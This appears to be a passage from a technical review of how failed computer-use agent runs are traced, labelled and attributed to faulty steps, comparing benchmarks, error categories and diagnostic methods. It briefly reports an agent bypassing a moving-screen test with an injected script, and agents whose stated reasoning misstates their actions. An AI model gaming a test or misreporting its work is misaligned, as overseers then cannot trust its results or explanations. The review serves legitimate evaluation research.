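| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63.5% | 91.4% | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 46.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.1% | 87.6% | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.4% | 86.7% | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 37.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 39.1% | 83.8% | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 15.2% |
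| Claude Sonnet 5 | 38.7% | 44.8% | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 38.4% |
| GLM-4.6V | 30.7% | 81.0% | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 12.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 28.1% | 14.3% | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 8.0% |
| Holo 3.1 | 26.1% | 13.3% | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 5.4% |

Each row uses the higher of the model's two reasoning or token settings, and the ordering columns come from the version without a task description. For drags, for example, F1 combines the share of real drags the model finds with the share of its "drag" answers that are right. A perfect score is 1.

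Gemini 3.6 Flash had the best ordering result in any setting, at 64.1%. Models recognised clicks easily, but drags and key commands were much harder, and no model recovered the exact keys even half the time. Changing the reasoning setting made little difference. Adding the task description improved decoy identification by 6.9 points on average but worsened the ordering of ordinary sets by 2.2 points. With the description, Claude Opus 4.8 found the decoy 97.1% of the time but got the whole answer right on only 51.4% of the decoy items. GLM-4.6V and MiniMax M3 just repeated the order in which the images arrived in about 38% to 46% of their wrong answers.

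Skill at using a computer did not guarantee skill at ordering the sets. Holo 3.1 has a reported OSWorld score of 80.4%, close to Claude Opus 4.8's 82.3%, yet it ordered fewer than half as many sets correctly as Opus did.

It's less clear which kind of change misleads models most. Pillai and colleagues grouped the recordings by the difficulty each was meant to contain. The worst results came from tasks in which something changed midway, such as a late cancellation. Gemini 3.6 Flash averaged 47.7% on these tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 44.9%. Both scored about as well on the hidden-state recordings as they did overall. But the labels apply to whole recordings, so three screenshots from a "hidden state" task may contain no hidden change.

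Diagnosing a real run should be easier than these scores suggest, because someone reading a trace knows the order of the screenshots and usually has the logged actions. But real traces also include the ambiguous transitions that the reviewers removed from the test. The scores probably overstate the models' ability because they keep the best of several attempts per item, and newer models have come out since the July 2026 tests. The safest conclusion is that control software should log actions where it can, so that a judge doesn't have to reconstruct them from screenshots.

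### Stated reasoning as evidence

At step 21 of the chart run, the agent wrote that "Points and Lines" was already selected. The annotators could call the mistake a perception error because of that sentence. Without it, the trace would show only that the agent moved on from a dialog in which "Points Only" was highlighted. The agent might have misread the dialog, forgotten that the user wanted lines, or meant to change the subtype later. Each of these would be a failure at step 21, but in a different component of the agent.

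Developers often can't get a commercial model's full reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking*, its documentation on how Claude models reason before answering, states that no setting returns the raw reasoning. Developers can ask for a summary, which a different model writes. By default, newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, return an empty text field instead, so developers who don't change the setting will have no reasoning to read when a run fails. Asking the model to write out its internal reasoning in the answer may trigger a refusal.

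OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, in which OpenAI hides the raw reasoning of its hosted models and returns a summary only on request. Its computer-use model supports a "concise" summary. The response does include a count of the hidden reasoning tokens (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). In one example in the documentation, they make up 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens. Open-weight models, which developers can run themselves, can return their full reasoning, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to do this for the company's own open model.

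A summary can omit the clause that explains the failure. "Checked the chart settings and continued" would be a fair summary of step 21, but it leaves out the agent's false belief. Some agents write no explanation. For example, one *DeskForge* prompt tells the model to reply with only the next action, as code.

Recording an agent's full reasoning has limits as well, because agents do not always do what they say. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), a collection of annotated agent traces, gives an example in which an agent wrote that it would now call a search agent with a detailed task, but its code only printed the task on the screen. In another, an agent asserted that a variable did not seem to contain file paths, without any evidence or further checking. *CUADebug* has a label for mismatches between action and intention. In its slide-number run, the agent meant to select text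 but selected a frame because of an inaccurate click. These examples do not show how often such mismatches occur.

A good trace at least shows such mismatches. It's harder to tell whether a stated reason that fits the action actually led to it. The agent in the chart wizard might have moved on out of habit and written the sentence about the subtype as a justification, and the trace would look the same. A diagnosis based only on stated reasoning is therefore a guess, though the reasoning is useful for suggesting what went wrong and for checking against the screen.

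### Several actions in one step

Some agents send a batch of actions at once, and the control software carries them out in order. For example, an agent might click a form field, type an employee number, press Tab and click "Submit" in one batch. If the software takes a screenshot only at the end, the trace may show that the form was rejected but not which of the four actions went wrong. The first click may have missed, so that the number went into the wrong field.

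The trace should number each action within its batch and record the action's result and time. In *cua-speedrun*, taking a screenshot does not change the desktop, so the control software could also capture an image after every action without showing it to the agent. Those images would need to be marked as unseen by the agent, or a reviewer might conclude that the agent ignored a warning it never saw.

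Batches also complicate comparisons. The agent counts each batch as one step, so an attribution method that names the right batch has found the right step by that count, but it may not identify which action in the batch caused the failure.

### Storage and private data

Screenshots of a benchmark run take up little storage. One pass through the 108 tasks of OSWorld 2.0, at up to 500 steps each, produces at most about 54,000 screenshots, or 27 gigabytes at half a megabyte each. Keeping a screenshot from before and after each action adds little, since the one taken after a step usually serves as the one before the next. By contrast, recording ten images a second, as Pillai and colleagues did, produces 36,000 an hour.

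Privacy is the harder problem once agents work for real users. A screenshot captures whatever is in view, including a bank balance or a pop-up message from a colleague. Pillai and colleagues avoided much of this by recording purpose-made tasks without live accounts and removing sensitive content before release. A company with real customers can't limit its recordings to such tasks, and removing sensitive content may destroy evidence. For example, if an agent misread a digit in an identification number, blacking out the number hides the mistake.

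*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a lighter record, with an optional short preview of each prompt and an optional hash, a fixed-length code computed from the content. Matching hashes show that two prompts were the same without revealing them. Hashes could also flag identical screenshots, although a blinking cursor would change the hash even if nothing else on the screen had changed. A hash can't be used to find a label that the agent misread, because the screenshot's content can't be read from it.

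### Existing trace formats

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does as spans, which are timed records of single operations, such as a call to a model or a tool. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* specifies the names and fields for language models, including the model, the number of tokens, the tool and any error type. By default, programs that follow the conventions do not record instructions, inputs or outputs, because these are often large and sensitive. Tool arguments and results are also optional. For live products where size or sensitivity is a concern, the conventions recommend storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the trace.

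A default trace of step 21 would contain the model's name, some token counts, the tool's name and the times, but no error, because the click worked. A developer who turned on every option could store the coordinates among the tool's arguments and the screenshot as its result. But the conventions have no specific tool fields for the screens before and after an action, the coordinate system or the state of the machine, so two developers may store the same click in incompatible ways. The conventions are also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they moved to their own repository in June 2026 and had no official release by 21 August.

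*TRAIL* shows that detailed traces in this style let annotators attach each error to a particular span. It contains 148 traces, with 1,987 spans in total, of agents that search for information or fix software. Four annotators with experience in software and log debugging marked 841 errors. All the tasks are text-only, though, so the log already contains what the agent read. Spans that recorded a desktop agent's words and tool names in the same detail would still omit the screen it based its decision on.

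Other formats have similar gaps. *AgentTrace* (2026) separates an agent's deliberations from its operations and their context, which would help distinguish a bad plan from a bad click. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) compares formats from OpenAI, Anthropic, AWS and others, each with its own specification. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, finds that few formats cover reasoning, tool outputs and changes to the outside world together. The Desktop-Delta recorder is closer to what screen work requires, because it saves timed images around every event and stores coordinates as both pixels and fractions. But it recorded people, so it has no fields for a model's input or reasoning.

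### The minimum record

Naming a faulty step requires the least information, and replay requires the most. To continue a replay from a restored state, the same agent needs its earlier reasoning as well as the earlier screens. Anthropic and OpenAI can both return that reasoning in encrypted form for the developer to send back later, so the trace should include the encrypted blocks even though the developer can't read them.

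| Part of the record | To name the step | To name the component | To replay with a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request, final state and checker's verdict | Needed | Needed | Needed, along with the checker itself |
| Screens before and after each action | Needed | Needed, as the model received them | Needed to confirm that the restored state matches |
| Actions | Needed, numbered within each batch | Needed, with the model's coordinates and the executed ones | Needed in executable form |
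| Page structure | Helpful | Needed when the screenshot doesn't show what lay under a click | Helpful for checking the restored state |
| Stated reasoning | Helpful | Needed to separate misreading from bad planning; a summary may not be enough | Encrypted blocks needed if the same agent continues |
| Tool outputs and errors | Needed if the agent uses tools | Needed | Needed to rebuild the agent's history |
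| Times of actions and screenshots | Helpful | Needed to separate a missed click from a slow page | Needed where software responds slowly |
| Versions of the model, control software and applications | Helpful | Needed to identify environment failures | Needed |
| Machine state | Helpful for hidden changes | Helpful for hidden changes | Needed: a snapshot at the step, or a starting state from which the actions repeat reliably |

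## Failed runs read and labelled by people

The most direct way to learn why agents fail is to have people read the traces. A reader can compare each screen with what the agent wrote about it, or notice that the agent dropped a requirement forty steps earlier. This work is slow, so the studies are small. Their findings also differ on whether the most common cause of failure is bad reasoning, not checking results, misunderstanding the request or acting inaccurately. Some of these differences reflect real differences between agents and tasks, but many come from how the researchers defined their categories.

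### 184 failed desktop runs

The chart run and the slide-number run come from CUAErrorBench, the collection of labelled OSWorld failures in *CUADebug*. Six members of the research team labelled its 184 runs, working back from each failed result to the earliest new mistake. They recorded the step, the type of error, the evidence, what the agent should have done, and how confident they were. As evidence, they had to cite something concrete in the trace, such as a selected element or a mismatch between the agent's stated intention and the screen. More than one person labelled each run, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

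The error types form four families with 29 subtypes:

| Family | Subtypes | Examples | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen 3.5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reasoning and control | 13 | Ignored requirement, false memory, misjudged progress | 76 | 15 | 19 | 110 (59.8%) |
| Perception | 5 | Misread text, imagined button, overlooked message | 25 | 8 | 3 | 36 (19.6%) |
| Grounding and interaction | 4 | Wrong element, disabled target, wrong kind of click | 11 | 6 | 8 | 25 (13.6%) |
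| External and system | 7 | Slow response, unexpected dialog, step limit, faulty checker | 13 | 0 | 0 | 13 (7.1%) |
| All | 29 | | 125 | 29 | 30 | 184 |

The reasoning and control family accounts for 60% of failures, but it includes planning errors, verification errors and actions with the wrong arguments. A developer can't tell from that figure alone whether to work on planning, memory or checking. The subtypes are more specific, but with 184 runs spread over 29 subtypes, each has an average of about six.

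The mix of causes varies by agent. Grounding errors caused 9% of Claude's failures and 27% of Qwen's, though Qwen's 27% is eight runs. All 13 system failures occurred in Claude's runs. At the same rate, the other two agents would have had about six between them, so the researchers may have collected the runs under different conditions. All three agents are well behind the current leaders on OSWorld. An agent that passes nine tasks in ten avoids most failures like these, and its remaining failures may have quite different causes.

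The annotation tool showed annotators the screenshots, the agent's reasoning and a root cause proposed by CUADebugger, the project's own diagnostic agent. The annotators evidently did not just copy the proposals, since CUADebugger named the same step as the final label in fewer than a third of the Claude runs when the researchers tested it. But someone who has just read a plausible explanation may not look as hard for an earlier mistake, or may choose the suggested family when two would fit. Hiding the proposal from some of the annotators would show how much it influenced them.

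The *CUADebug* manuscript, which Weijia Zhang and colleagues submitted to the 2026 EMNLP conference, gives inconsistent totals. It mostly reports 125 Claude runs and 184 labels, but elsewhere it mentions 144 runs and 204 labels. The 20 extra labels could change the order of perception and grounding, but reasoning and control would still rank first.

### The causes in the audit of 150 runs

Dong and colleagues audited desktop and web runs, and the 122 genuine failures they found gave a different ranking. They adapted MAST, a set of categories that Cemri and colleagues built in 2025 for teams of agents. They dropped the categories that need more than one agent, added grounding errors, and gave verification more prominence.

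| Family | Causes, with number of runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and feedback | Repeating an action that has no effect (36), stopping too early (8), missing or wrong check (4) | 39.3% |
| Planning and specification | Repeating a failed plan (20), violating the request (18), relying on a feature that doesn't exist (5) | 35.2% |
| Execution and grounding | Wrong position or control (9), invalid tool use (6), losing earlier information (2) | 13.9% |
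| None of these | (6) | 4.9% |
| Record doesn't separate the families | (8) | 6.6% |

Repeating an action that does nothing is the largest single cause, at 29.5%.

The researchers assign each run one cause, the earliest failure that makes it unsuccessful, even if a later symptom is easier to see. Repetition can have different causes, so they count it as a planning failure if the agent can't come up with another approach, and as a verification failure if the agent has a workable plan but doesn't notice that its action had no effect.

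Their example of a verification failure is the WorkArena agent that clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times. After two or three clicks, the unchanged screen was good evidence that clicking did nothing, but the agent kept clicking. This could also be labelled a planning failure, because the page showed "No Results" and the agent needed to notice this and find another way to search. The screenshots fit both labels, so the choice depends on what the reader thinks the agent had in mind.

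The ranking depends on judgements like this one. Verification leads planning by 48 runs to 43, so moving three borderline runs from verification to planning would reverse the order. The total for repetition is less sensitive to these judgements because it counts runs regardless of family. The agent got stuck repeating an action or a plan in 56 of the 122 failures (46%).

Dong and colleagues' rule can also give a different answer from the one in *CUADebug*. Suppose an agent clicks just beside a button and then repeats the click twenty times. Under the *CUADebug* rule, this is a grounding error, because the inaccurate click is the earliest new mistake. Under Dong and colleagues' rule, the cause is probably the agent's failure to notice the miss, because it had plenty of steps left to correct it. Their rule therefore tends to classify runs as verification errors when *CUADebug* would classify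 them as grounding errors.

### Did the agent ever face the difficulty?

To find out whether agents had faced the difficulties in their tasks, the OSWorld 2.0 researchers labelled runs by Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3. *OSWORLD 2.0* covers ten difficulties, from changing requirements to screens that move between the screenshot and the click, and each one in a run gets one of three labels:

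- **Handled**: the agent reached the difficulty and dealt with it, possibly through a legitimate workaround.
- **Blocked**: the agent reached the difficulty and failed because of it.
- **Untested**: the agent never got that far, failed for an unrelated reason, or took a shortcut past the difficulty.

The six moving-screen tasks show why labelling runs helps. GPT-5.5 completed three and Opus 4.7 completed two, but one of GPT-5.5's passes is labelled Untested. In that run, GPT-5.5 passed Chrome's built-in dinosaur game by injecting a script that read the game's pixels and generated the key presses, without waiting for the model to process a screenshot. Excluding that run, each agent completed two tasks, so these results don't show that GPT-5.5 is better with moving targets.

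A score can also be too low. In a student-visa task, Opus 4.7 noticed that a bank certificate showed \$12,000 when the programme required \$18,000. It asked the simulated user for a corrected certificate, checked it and submitted the application, but lost points because of how the checker standardised an answer. The run still counts as Handled because the difficulty being tested was asking the user.

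The researchers conclude that agents are weakest at recovering and keeping track of hidden state, which covers information missing from the request, long sets of items, conflicting sources and changing requirements. They say tasks with these four difficulties score lowest, but their table of raw scores doesn't support that. Opus 4.7 had partial scores between 45% and 53% on those tasks, and lower scores on tasks that involve following a tutorial (43%) and on media editing (44%). GPT-5.5 also had its lowest score on tutorials. The conclusion therefore has to rest on the Blocked labels.

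### Five recurring failures in long tasks

The OSWorld 2.0 team also read runs from all of its agents to see how they failed. It describes five patterns:

- Agents miss information. They forget a required file format, overlook something that appears during the run, or carry on when they should ask the user.
- They act on an outdated screen. In a hotel-booking task, a pop-up keeps moving, so the click lands where the close button used to be.
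- They lack knowledge of the field. One agent rebuilt a metal bracket in the design program FreeCAD from an engineering drawing. The model looked right, but it scored only 0.35 because some of its dimensions were wrong.
- They don't check the result, or they notice a problem and don't fix it.
- They lose early information over hundreds of steps. In the expense-claim task, one run took 493 steps and scored 0.76, with errors in the daily allowances and missing images in the attachments.

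The purchase-order task combines several of these. The agent plays an accountant who fills in an order form according to rules a manager posted in a chat channel. While the agent works, the manager grants an exception for a camera. Later she raises the hardware limit from \$1,000 to \$2,000 and changes the approved supplier. The agent has to notice each message, work out which earlier decisions are now wrong, and change the form.

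Three agents failed the same task in different ways. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row when it should have added new ones. Opus 4.7 kept the form intact but missed a late approval for a Salesforce purchase. MiniMax M3 missed the same approval, changed the protected row and wrongly added rejected requests to the form. The task's changing requirements explain the missed approval but not GPT-5.5's overwritten row, so a low score could have either of two unrelated causes.

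The task also shows a weakness in tracing a failure back to the earliest new mistake. Suppose an agent rejects a \$1,500 computer based on the original limit. That decision is correct until the new message arrives twenty steps later. The agent's mistake is never going back to the chat, and an annotator could place that omission at the notification, at the next decision about hardware or at the final submission.

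The researchers give no counts for the five patterns, and the patterns overlap. For example, they use the purchase-order task to illustrate both missed information and failed verification. A developer can use the descriptions to recognise failures, but not to find out which pattern is most common.

### Two phone studies with opposite results

Studies of phone agents show how much the ranking can change. For *ElderBench*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 people in China aged 59 to 84 and collected 249 tasks that the interviewees wanted an agent to do. The researchers then read all 63 failed runs of AutoGLM, a phone agent, on the 130 tasks it attempted in live apps.

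In 36 of the 63 failures (57.1%), the agent misunderstood the request or didn't recognise that it couldn't carry it out. Another 21 (33.3%) came from bad planning or losing track of progress, and four from wrong assumptions about the phone, such as which apps it had. Only two (3.2%) involved a misplaced tap or an incorrectly formed action. Because the sample is small, the true share of these errors could be as high as about 11%.

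The wording of the tasks explains much of this. Some people described a problem, such as sound too low to hear, instead of giving an instruction. AutoGLM treated such complaints as questions, when the person wanted it to turn up the volume. Zhan and colleagues rewrote 100 of the requests as short, explicit instructions, and AutoGLM's successes rose from 37 to 61. OSWorld's instructions are usually explicit already, so the same agent would probably have a much smaller share of misunderstood requests there.

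Zheng, Cui and colleagues (2025) found in *NaturalGAIA* that operational errors, in which the agent sees the screen correctly but acts imprecisely, were the largest type for every combination of agent and model, at 19% to 30%. The tasks require an agent to look up a chain of facts across several apps, from a request that contains irrelevant details and gives the steps out of order. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had planning and reasoning errors in only 2.9% of cases.

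These percentages seem to be shares of all attempts, including successful ones, because the agents' success rates correspond to 35 tasks, and Claude's 2.9% for planning and 11.4% for missing knowledge equal 1/35 and 4/35. If so, operational errors make up well over a third of Claude's failures, and the gap between this study and *ElderBench* is wider than the raw percentages show.

Part of the gap comes from what each study counts as an operational error. Zheng and colleagues include clicks that miss because a pop-up appeared while the model was still processing. *CUADebug* has a system subtype for timing problems, and the OSWorld 2.0 team treats acting on an outdated screen as a separate pattern. Where the diagnosis begins also matters. Zheng and colleagues start from the individual lookup that failed, which makes it harder to see that a plan sent the agent to the wrong app several steps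 earlier.

### One run under four sets of categories

The categories line up poorly, even where their names are similar:

| Study | Tasks | Largest family | Misreading the screen | Wrong target or action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CUADebug* | OSWorld | Reasoning and control, 59.8% | 19.6% | 13.6% |
| Dong and colleagues | OSWorld and four web benchmarks | Verification, 39.3% | No category | 13.9%, including lost information |
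| Zhan and colleagues | Phone requests from older adults | Misunderstood or impossible request, 57.1% | Combined with wrong actions | 3.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Lookups across apps, mostly on phones | Operational errors | 3.3% to 7.1% of attempts with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% to 30% of attempts |

Dong and colleagues classify the agent's 27 clicks on "ALL RESULTS" as a verification failure. *CUADebug* would put them under reasoning and control, perhaps as a misread outcome. Zhan and colleagues put repeated operations under planning and state tracking. Zheng and colleagues have no verification category, so they would have to choose between planning and operation. A developer comparing the headline figures would see the same behaviour counted as up to four different problems.

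*CUADebug* classifies the chart run, where the agent misread a highlighted option, as a perception error. Dong and colleagues have no perception category, and would probably have to call it a missed check or place it outside their families. So their result doesn't show that misreading the screen is rare. Their planning and verification families total 75%, compared with 60% for the similarly broad family in *CUADebug*. Some of that difference may be perception errors that were counted in those two families because they had no category of their own.

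The number of labels allowed per run also affects how common a problem appears. In a separate analysis of OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 drafted labels for the behaviours in each run, with no limit on the number, and people checked them. Problems with reading or locating things on the screen appeared in 61% of MiniMax M3's runs, 46% of Opus 4.7's and 20% of GPT-5.5's. These shares are far higher than the grounding figures in the studies that assigned each run a single cause, presumably because agents often recover from such problems or fail for some larger reason.

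GPT-5.5's figure is also low because it clicked less often and so had fewer chances to click in the wrong place. It relied mainly on code, files or programming interfaces in 77 of its 108 runs, while Opus 4.7 did so in 15. Changing the software around a model can also reduce errors. When Zheng and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a new module for carrying out actions, which read the phone's page structure as well as its screenshots, operational errors fell from 25.6% to 20.0% and perceptual errors from 7.1% to 3.3%.

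### How far raters agree

Even with a fixed set of categories, two people may label the same run differently. Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of runs on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

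In Dong and colleagues' audit, the two human groups agreed on 85.6% of the 104 runs they both reviewed, but their kappa was only 0.59. Most of the runs were genuine failures, so the groups would have agreed about 65% of the time by chance. Kappa was 0.36 across all four raters (two human groups and two judge models), and ranged from 0.19 to 0.32 between one human group and one model. These figures would be higher on a typical sample, since the 104 runs include all the models' disagreements.

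The figures also seem to concern the verdict (whether the run really failed), not the cause. For causes, the audit gives only the agreement between the two judge models, which was 0.41, compared with 0.71 for verdicts. The models disagreed on 74 runs. They disagreed on the verdict in only about 11 of these, and in the other 63 or so they agreed that the agent had failed but not on why.

People might agree on causes better than the models did, but the audit doesn't report how often people agreed, and *CUADebug* reports only the labels that remained after discussion. Discussion and majority votes give every run a label, but they don't clarify vague boundaries between causes. The judges disagreed about causes so often that the five-run gap between verification and planning is much too small to rely on.

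### Letting a model invent the categories

Human labelling is slow and the categories are partly arbitrary, so a developer might ask a language model to derive the categories from the failures. *CUADebug* tried this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which started with no categories and read failed Claude runs one at a time. After each run, the model had to reuse, add, rename or split a category, or merge two, and it carried the resulting list into the next run.

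The researchers repeated the exercise with four random orders of the same runs. One pass covered all 144 runs, while the other three stopped after 47 to 55. A judge model compared the resulting lists and found no subtype with a matching name in any of the six pairs. The top-level structures differed too. The complete pass had 40 subtypes and was still adding more when it ended.

Matching by name can understate the overlap between lists, because two lists may describe the same errors in different words. The researchers had a judge model map each list onto the 29 human subtypes. Individual lists covered 15% to 28% of the subtypes, and all four together covered about 40%.

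The researchers conclude that people have to supply a stable set of categories. The evidence for this is thin, although the order of the runs clearly affected the lists. Three of the passes covered only about a third of the runs, and some human subtypes may not have occurred in those runs. The researchers also argue that a shortage of data can't be the explanation, because the list kept growing in the complete pass. If anything, that growth suggests there was a shortage, since the list might have settled down with more runs.

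The experiment also didn't compare the results with those of several groups of people building categories from the same runs in different orders. People might not have converged either. For example, Dong and colleagues and the *CUADebug* team both studied OSWorld failures, but one made perception a main family of failures and the other left it out.

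## Language models that read a failed run and name the faulty step

Zhang and colleagues needed about 84 hours of annotators' time to label the 184 failures in Who&When, and each annotator was unsure of 15% to 30% of their cases. So in May 2025 they tested whether a language model could read the logs and name the faulty step instead. The models did badly. Most later methods change how the model reads a run to prevent a particular kind of error.

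### Three ways to read a log

The Who&When logs come from 127 teams of language-model agents that failed to answer questions requiring web searches or files. An algorithm assembled 126 of the teams, one for each question, and their logs have only 5 to 10 steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team with separate agents for tasks such as browsing and reading files, and they have up to 130 steps. The diagnosing model gets the question and the text of the log, and has to name the responsible agent and the decisive step. Zhang and colleagues tried three procedures:

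- Whole log at once: the model reads everything in one call and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model reads the first step and decides whether it contains an error that could hinder the task. If not, it reads the first two steps and judges the second, and so on. The procedure ends at the first step the model objects to.
- Binary search: the model reads the whole log and decides which half contains the critical mistake. It then reads only that half and chooses again, until one step is left.

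Suppose a log has $n$ steps of about $T$ tokens each, the question and instructions take $C$ tokens, and the step-by-step procedure stops at step $i$. The three procedures then read about

$$C + nT, \qquad iC + \frac{i(i+1)}{2}\,T, \qquad \lceil \log_2 n \rceil\, C + 2nT$$

tokens. For a 50-step log, that means one call, up to 50 calls and six calls. Going step by step is expensive because the model rereads the growing log each time. If it gets to step 50, it has read over 25 times as much log text as in the single call.

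The first results, with GPT-4o as the reader, were these:

| Procedure | Tokens per long log | Right agent | Right step | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 17,106 | 53.5% | 8.7% | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| Step by step | 87,720 | 32.1% | 14.2% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Binary search | 34,659 | 40.5% | 13.6% | 20.3% | 6.9% |
| Random guess, as reported | – | 20.6% | 11.6% | 19.1% | 4.2% |

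The accuracies are averages over tests in which the model was given the correct answer to the question and tests in which it wasn't. The paper's two headline figures, 53.5% for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% for identifying the faulty step, come from different procedures.

The reported random baseline looks too high for the short logs. These logs average 8.7 steps, according to *TRAJDEBUG*, and none has more than ten, so picking a step at random should succeed about 12% of the time. Compared with that 12%, reading a whole short log at once did about as well as guessing, and the other two procedures did somewhat better.

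In a binary search, the model can't recover from choosing the wrong half. When it checks the steps in order, it can't see whether the agent later repaired a mistake, and the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of steps. If the model wrongly objects to 3% of correct steps, it has a 22% chance of getting past 49 correct steps to a mistake at step 50.

Zhang and colleagues also combined two procedures, having the model first read the whole log to name the agent at fault and then go through that agent's actions step by step. This found the right step in 12.3% of the long logs and used almost nine times as many tokens as a single reading.

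Giving the model the correct answer to the question also helped, raising the step-by-step result on short logs from 15.3% to 25.5%. A developer working with a benchmark usually has that answer, but someone diagnosing a customer's failed run doesn't.

Much of the weakness was due to the models of the time. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave Claude Opus 5 whole logs without the correct answers. It correctly named the faulty step in 46.4% of short logs and 22.4% of long ones.

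### Choosing among several mistakes

A failed run usually contains more than one mistake. Annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* found 381 local errors in 50 failed runs, an average of 7.6 per run, and counted one error in each run as critical. Of the other 331, the agents later repaired 62%. Another 31% persisted to the end, and 7% were never repaired but had no effect, such as a miscount of search results that no later decision relied on. A language model that stops at the first mistake when diagnosing a run will therefore often name a harmless one.

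AgentRx, the system built by Barke and colleagues, begins by collecting evidence of mistakes and leaves the choice among them until the end:

1. It converts the log to a common format.
2. A model writes rules for the whole run, based on the descriptions of the available tools and on a policy document if there is one.
3. At each step, the model adds rules based on the request and on what has happened so far.
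4. Each rule has a condition for when it applies and a test. For example, a rule might apply only when the agent cancels an order, and test whether the order was still pending. A program runs the test if the data is structured, and a model judges it otherwise.
5. AgentRx records every broken rule with its step number and the evidence.
6. A judge model reads the run, this record and a checklist of questions about nine possible causes. It picks the first step whose evidence is enough to explain the failure, and it can ignore a broken rule that turned out not to matter.

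The T-shirt count described earlier is the kind of rule written in step 3. Barke and colleagues tested the system on 170 failed runs, mostly from agents that work through text and tool calls. They report that it located the critical step 75% more often on average than earlier methods.

AgentRx checks each step for violations but leaves it to the final judge to work out which ones mattered. *TRAJDEBUG* adds a procedure for following each error through the rest of the run:

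1. A model prepares three versions of each step, from full detail to a bare outline. To examine a step, it reads that step in full, the previous two in moderate detail and only the outline of everything earlier.
2. It looks for a conflict between something the agent said or did and something it should have respected, such as the request or an earlier observation. It has to quote both sides word for word, or drop the error.
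3. It groups conflicts that concern the same thing, so a misread date that the agent uses in five later steps counts as one error.
4. It checks whether the agent later corrected the error and whether the error left a lasting effect. An irreversible action counts as one, and so does a fault that persists in later steps or in the result, or a correction that used up more than half of the run.
5. It discards errors without such an effect, and a model then picks the one that best explains the failure.

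In the chart run, this procedure would discard a misspelled "Total" that the agent fixed one step later.

Both systems are harder to use on screens. Requiring a model to quote both sides keeps it from inventing errors in a text log, but in the chart run only the agent's side is text. A model would first have to describe the highlighted option in words, and if it misread the dialog as the agent did, it would find no conflict. An AgentRx rule about the selected chart type would have the same problem.

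### Mistaking the symptom for the cause

Readers often focus on the step where a mistake becomes visible. Bakish and colleagues illustrate this with a short log in which the error began at step 2 but was easiest to see at step 3. A model reading the raw log picked step 3, but the same model picked step 2 when it had a graph showing which steps had passed the error on.

One agent builds an influence graph, and a separate agent reads it. The builder reads parts of the log and creates nodes that each cover one or more steps by the same agent. A node for a piece of work records what the agent received and produced. The builder then links later work to any earlier work it inherited something from, noting what was passed on and how it caused trouble. A critic checks the graph against the log for up to three rounds, and a refiner corrects any problems the critic finds.

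The language model starts from a suspicious node and follows the links backwards. It may blame an earlier node only if the log shows that the later node has the error described on the link. When no remaining link explains the failure, the model reads the underlying steps and names one as faulty.

The full system helped most with late mistakes. With Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy on failures that began at step 5 or later rose from 10.8% with the raw log to 40.5% with the full system. When this model named the wrong step from the raw log, it still named the right agent 76% of the time, so it usually identified the rough location of the fault.

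However, a much simpler change produced most of the gain for the weaker models. Grouping consecutive steps by the same agent, with no graph or new information, raised accuracy on the short logs from 20.6% to 48.4% for Sonnet 4 and from 19.8% to 45.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Such large gains suggest that the models were struggling partly to keep track of the steps, not only to understand the failure. Opus 5 gained only 2.4 points from grouping, or three of the 125 logs. With the full system, it reached 55.2%, getting 11 more logs right than it did from the raw logs.

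The reader agent relied on the graph alone in only 1.6% of cases and opened several log steps in 86.5%. But the first step it opened was also its final answer 61% of the time, so a misleading graph could easily lead it to the wrong step.

Links like these would suit the slide-number run, where every later formatting step acted on the wrong selection. But a graph built only from the agent's words would probably record that the agent had selected the text it intended to select.

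### Losing track in a long run

In the first Who&When tests, all three procedures found almost none of the decisive steps in the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps. The whole-log method sometimes came close, with an answer within five steps of the labeled one in 43% of the Magentic-One logs. Newer methods also do worse on longer runs. *TRAJDEBUG* identified the right step in 53% of customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, but in only 24% of coding runs, which averaged 120. The coding runs may be harder for other reasons too.

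*GUIDE* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) handles long screen-based runs by dividing them into subtasks. First, a model reads a text summary of the actions, without screenshots, and marks where each subtask ends and the next begins. Then a vision-language model examines each subtask with its screenshots. It labels the subtask a success, a partial success or a failure, lists the steps that went wrong and suggests a fix for each. It also gets a list of the other subtasks, so that it doesn't penalise the agent for work done in those. Finally, a model reads all the diagnoses and decides whether the whole run succeeded.

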